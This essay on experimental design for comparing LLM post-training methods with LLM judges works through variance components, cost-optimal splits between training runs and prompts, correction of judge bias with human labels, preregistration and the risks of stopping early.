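In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each MT-Bench question ten times and then score the answers. With one answer per question and a single judge, differences in the judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. Those differences cancel when the same judge scores both models being compared, but a judge's preference for particular models remains. Four of the five judges scored Gemini 3 Flash 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash.

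Shares of the variance in single scores can mislead in the other direction, because a small component can dominate the final error if adding prompts doesn't shrink it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to differences between whole repeats of an evaluation. One pairwise verdict near a 50% win rate has a variance of 2,500 squared points. A standard deviation of one point between training runs adds less than a tenth of a percent, yet it accounts for four fifths of the variance of the average over 4,900 prompts.

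Studies that retrain models disagree about how much results vary between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question benchmark. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores from three training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Re-evaluating fixed checkpoints on two small sets of math problems gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, so retraining added little detectable variation.

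None of these studies measured the variation from prompts, answers, judges and training runs together on a preference benchmark. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of prompts, answers and judges but didn't train any models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* repeated the training but reported only one overall spread for each method. The largest unknown is how much a judge's preferences favor one training method over another when both start from the same base model. Messing notes that the analysis omits the interaction between judge and model, and Anand measured it only for systems that differ widely.

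### A design for detecting two points

Suppose a researcher wants 80% power to detect that method B wins 52% of its comparisons with DPO, two points above an even split. The standard error must then be at most 0.71 points, which means a variance of at most 0.51 squared points.

The variance equation needs a value for each component, and these are partly guesses:

- Checkpoints trained with the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point.
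- The judge's inconsistency makes up a tenth of a verdict's variance, or 250 squared points, as in Ayyagari's tests of Gemini.
- True differences between prompts make up a fifth, or 500. On one math benchmark, Wang found that the noise from the choice of questions was usually less than half the noise from sampled answers, measured as standard errors, which implies a fifth of the variance or less.
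- Sampled answers make up the remaining 1,750.

With *m* runs per method, *n* shared prompts, *k* answers per prompt and *j* verdicts per pair of answers, the design must satisfy

$$\frac{500}{n}+\frac{2}{m}+\frac{1{,}750}{nkm}+\frac{250}{nkjm}\le 0.51$$

One run per method is too few because the second term alone is 2, which exceeds the limit. Three runs are also too few, because the term is still 0.67. Four runs bring it just under the limit, leaving only 0.01 for everything else.

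A DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model took six GPU-hours in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, or $18 at that study's rate of $3 an hour. At that price, training one checkpoint with each of two methods costs $36. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a judge's verdict at a cent or less. If a verdict costs a full cent, each generated answer costs a tenth of a cent, and prompts are free, comparing the two checkpoints on one prompt costs 1.2 cents.

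| Runs per method | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Verdicts per pair of answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | $4,900 |
| 5 | 8,180 | 1 | 1 | $670 |
| 6 | 4,720 | 1 | 1 | $560 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 1 | 1 | $550 |
| 7 | 2,870 | 2 | 1 | $730 |
| 7 | 3,420 | 1 | 2 | $780 |
| 10 | 2,260 | 1 | 1 | $630 |
| 20 | 1,460 | 1 | 1 | $1,070 |

Seven runs per method and 3,500 prompts is the cheapest combination, though anything from six to eight runs costs nearly the same. Second answers and second verdicts are a poor use of money here, because seven pairs of checkpoints already supply seven answers per method to every prompt. (The judge should still see each method's answer first on half the prompts, so that position bias cancels.)

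AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can't meet the target under these assumptions. The prompt term alone would be 0.62, however much the researcher spent on training and judging. Sampling several answers per prompt becomes useful if the methods behave more alike. For two runs from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from sampled answers. With that ratio, eight runs per method and three answers per prompt would meet the target on AlpacaEval for about $520.

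### The square-root rule

The table assumes that every pair of checkpoints answers the same prompts. If prompts are plentiful, giving each pair its own set achieves the same precision with less of the budget. The variance between prompts then shrinks with the total number of verdicts, as does the noise from answers and judging, and the total variance is 2/*m* plus 2,500 divided by the total number of verdicts.

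The cheapest split spends money on each source in proportion to the square root of its variance times its unit price. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) traces the idea that variance and cost jointly determine the allocation to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1934. For this design, the lowest possible cost is

$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{36\times 2}+\sqrt{0.012\times 2{,}500}\right)^2}{0.51}\approx \$380$$

About 61% of the budget goes to training and 39% to evaluation. After rounding to whole runs, this split gives seven runs per method, with each pair of runs tested on its own set of about 1,590 prompts.

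The same rule shows how far each assumption moves the answer:

| Situation | Runs per method | Prompts per pair of runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 7 | 1,590 | $390 |
| Judge agrees with people 70% of the time | 10 | 5,040 | $960 |
| Prompts that double the gap between methods | 5 | 1,140 | $250 |
| That judge and those prompts together | 7 | 2,490 | $460 |
| Standard deviation between runs of 0.6 points | 3 | 3,090 | $220 |
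| Standard deviation between runs of 3.6 points | 60 | 530 | $2,540 |
| Training costs $200 per run | 5 | 4,550 | $2,270 |

In the second row, the two-point difference is in human preference, and the judge's errors shrink it to 0.8 points. The errors also shrink the differences between runs by the same factor, so only the evaluation noise grows relative to the difference being measured. The evaluation variance rises about sixfold on that relative scale, but the total cost rises only 2.5 times.

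This also assumes that the judge makes independent errors on each pair of checkpoints. If it instead misjudged the methods in the same way whenever a prompt was reused, a design that shares prompts across pairs could cost around $5,500. Giving each pair its own prompts avoids this problem and still costs $960.

Prompts matched to the models' level cut the cost by only about a third even if they double the gap between methods, because they also double the differences between training runs of the same method. The result also applies only to prompts of that kind.

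The standard deviation between runs matters most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured it at 0.6 for DPO and 3.6 for SimPO and IPO, and the cost differs more than elevenfold between those two values. A researcher who doesn't know this standard deviation can't tell whether three runs are enough or sixty are too few.

All these designs treat the standard deviation as known. If the researcher estimates it from the experiment itself, using each pair's win rate as one observation, the starting design grows to nine runs per method and about $500. Tuning the methods fairly is an additional expense and can cost more than the comparison. Trying six values of β with three learning rates, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did for most methods, takes 18 runs per method, or about $650 for two methods.

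Most papers start from one run per method and about 800 prompts. Under the starting assumptions, the prompts, answers and verdicts contribute a variance of 3.1 and the runs contribute 2.0. Another $46 would pay for about 3,800 more prompts, or for a second pair of runs tested on 805 new prompts. Either would cut the total variance from 5.1 to about 2.5. After buying the prompts, though, the researcher would gain almost nothing from more of them and should spend the next dollar on training.

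### What the judge's bias adds to the bill

None of these designs corrects a judge that favors one method. Correction takes human labels, and at an assumed $5 each they quickly become the largest expense. With an 80% accurate judge and the correction that Arawjo recommends, the square-root rule gives a total of about $20,000:

| Purchase | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 3,550 | $17,700 |
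| Judge comparisons | 54,300 | $650 |
| Training runs per method | 47 | $1,700 |

The 47 runs cost little compared with the labels. Reducing the run variance leaves more of the 0.51 for the labels, so the researcher needs fewer of them. A 90% accurate judge would lower the total cost to about $12,500, and using people alone would raise it to $28,400. Improving the judge is therefore worth thousands of dollars if the researcher intends to correct it, and a few hundred otherwise.

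*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing money between cheap scores and expensive labels. It also recommends spending a larger share on labels when several methods use the same correction, since the cost is spread over all of them. That saving depends on the judge making the same errors on every method, and a new training method may change those errors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests also saving money by buying expensive labels where the cheap rater is most likely to be wrong. This works only if the size of the judge's errors varies predictably from prompt to prompt.

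Using several judges costs much less than buying human labels, but it reduces only the error from tastes that the judges don't share. If Anand's estimate of how judges' tastes affect win rates applied here, those tastes would add 22 squared points to the variance with one judge, and it would take more than 40 judges to bring that below 0.51. But if the effect on two related checkpoints were a tenth as large in points, the added variance would be only 0.22 squared points with one judge and 0.04 with five.

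Zhu and colleagues shuffle the prompts and assign five judges to them in rotation, which costs about as much as using one judge if the judges' prices are similar. At five judge calls per MT-Bench question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time, compared with 20% with rotation.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* proposes allocating judge calls adaptively, with more calls where verdicts vary most, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to judges with different prices. Both aim to score individual answers accurately. Adaptive allocation would help only a little in comparing two methods, because the judge's inconsistency accounts for only a tenth of a verdict's variance in this design.

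### Planning the experiment

1. *Choose the claim.* The researcher decides on the smallest difference worth detecting, the kind of prompts it concerns, and whether it is a claim about two checkpoints or two methods.

2. *Run a pilot.* A few hundred prompts are enough for a rough estimate of the noise from answers and verdicts, but not of the variation between runs. On 300 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of 2.9 points, which hides a one-point difference between checkpoints. Four pairs of runs with 2,500 prompts each would cost about $260, more than half the price of the experiment. The researcher should therefore keep the pilot data, and look only at how much the results vary and not at which method is ahead. Pilots are also bad at picking winners. Verma mentions a comparison on 36 samples whose order changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

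3. *Check that the repeats are real.* Anand's provider initially returned stored responses for 99.8% of repeated judge calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The fault in PyTorch's sampler did the same for training runs.

4. *Estimate the components cautiously.* A standard deviation based on three runs of each of two methods could easily be a third too low, so it makes sense to plan for a value about 1.5 times the estimate.

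5. *Simulate the experiment.* A short program draws made-up runs, prompts, answers and verdicts with the estimated variances and a true two-point margin, applies the planned test, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power. Simulation can include ties and occasional failed runs, which the formulas leave out.

6. *Fix the analysis in advance.* The plan names the test, the judge's version, the rule for excluding failed runs and the point at which data collection stops.

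7. *Hold out prompts.* The researcher uses one set for tuning, another for choosing informative prompts, and a third, untouched set for the final comparison.

8. *Report the detectable effect.* The paper gives it next to the measured difference, along with the variance components, so that the next researcher can skip most of the pilot. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with a judge, 46% reported any uncertainty and only about 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation.

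The test must treat the training run as the unit of replication. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, points out that 200 evaluation questions don't provide 200 independent training seeds. It pairs runs that share a seed and applies a permutation test. If the methods are equally good, each pair's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test counts how many ways of flipping the signs give a total at least as extreme as the real one. With five pairs there are 32 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A significant result at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six pairs, however large the difference.

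In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of 12 judges scoring student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) wrote down the hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before collecting more than 110,000 scores. Sunkavalli made one amendment to the plan before calculating any of the main results, and reported two predictions that failed. One was that judges' strictness would change between versions but their agreement with people would not.

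The same study shows why the plan should name the judge's version. All five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and a provider withdrew one judge midway. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. An alignment researcher whose experiment runs for weeks could check for shifts by having the judge repeat a small set of comparisons.

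### Stopping early

Researchers often check results as they come in and are tempted to stop at the first significant one. If the methods are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. Testing after each fifth of the data raises this to 14%, and ten equally spaced tests raise it to 19%. A researcher who keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, because the measured difference keeps fluctuating and needs to cross the threshold only once.

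Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. In the two-point design, the standard error after a fifth of the data is 1.6 points, so only a measured lead of at least 3.1 points is significant. Anyone who stops there because the result is significant overstates the true lead by more than 50%.

Valid sequential tests use stricter thresholds. With five planned checks, Pocock's method requires 2.41 standard errors at every check instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 by the last check. It rarely stops very early, but in the worst case it needs only about 3% more data than a single test. These thresholds assume a known standard error, so a test based on only a few training runs needs somewhat higher thresholds.

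Some tests let researchers check the results at any time. They use a boundary that the results have at most a 5% chance of *ever* crossing if the methods are equal. This flexibility roughly doubles the data needed, and in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* it left one more of the nine neighboring MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved. These tests suit a public leaderboard that updates continually, but a few planned checks are better for an experiment with a fixed budget.

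A researcher who uses a sequential test to compare training methods should add a new batch of training runs before each check. If they only add prompts for the same two checkpoints, even a valid test will eventually detect a difference that arose by chance in training.

### What a small laboratory can do

A small laboratory can probably afford to train each method nine times at $18 per run. Longer runs or larger models are much harder to afford. At $2,000 per run, training two methods five times each costs $20,000 before any evaluation.

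The obvious way to save money is to train smaller models. A DPO run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model cost about $1 in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, so 20 runs of each of two methods would cost about $40. But that study's rankings of methods changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and also between tasks. At the smaller size, the methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the benchmark they had trained on, and only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. Small models are useful for finding bugs, rejecting unstable settings and rehearsing the analysis, but the final comparison still needs several runs at the model size that the conclusions will cover.

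Sharing seeds between methods can also reduce the number of runs. If two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, the run variance of their difference halves, and the two-point design needs four runs per method and costs about $260. This works best when the methods share an earlier stage of training, as in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. It may fail when they share only the order of the data. Across the three seeds in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with KTO's and −0.98 with SimPO's. Three seeds are far too few to estimate either correlation reliably, but a negative correlation would make sharing seeds worse than using separate ones.

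Several laboratories could pool their results. If four of them each trained two pairs of checkpoints and tested each pair on 1,600 new prompts, they would pay about $110 apiece. They would have to agree on the comparison beforehand and publish every result. Differences in their base models and data would add variance. If the true margin varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of two points, even eight laboratories would barely reach the target. But their average would describe how the method performs across different setups, which a single laboratory can't measure however much it spends.

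The last option is to look for a larger difference. Detecting five points instead of two takes one run per method and about 2,100 prompts, for roughly $60, as long as other studies have shown that runs vary by no more than a point.
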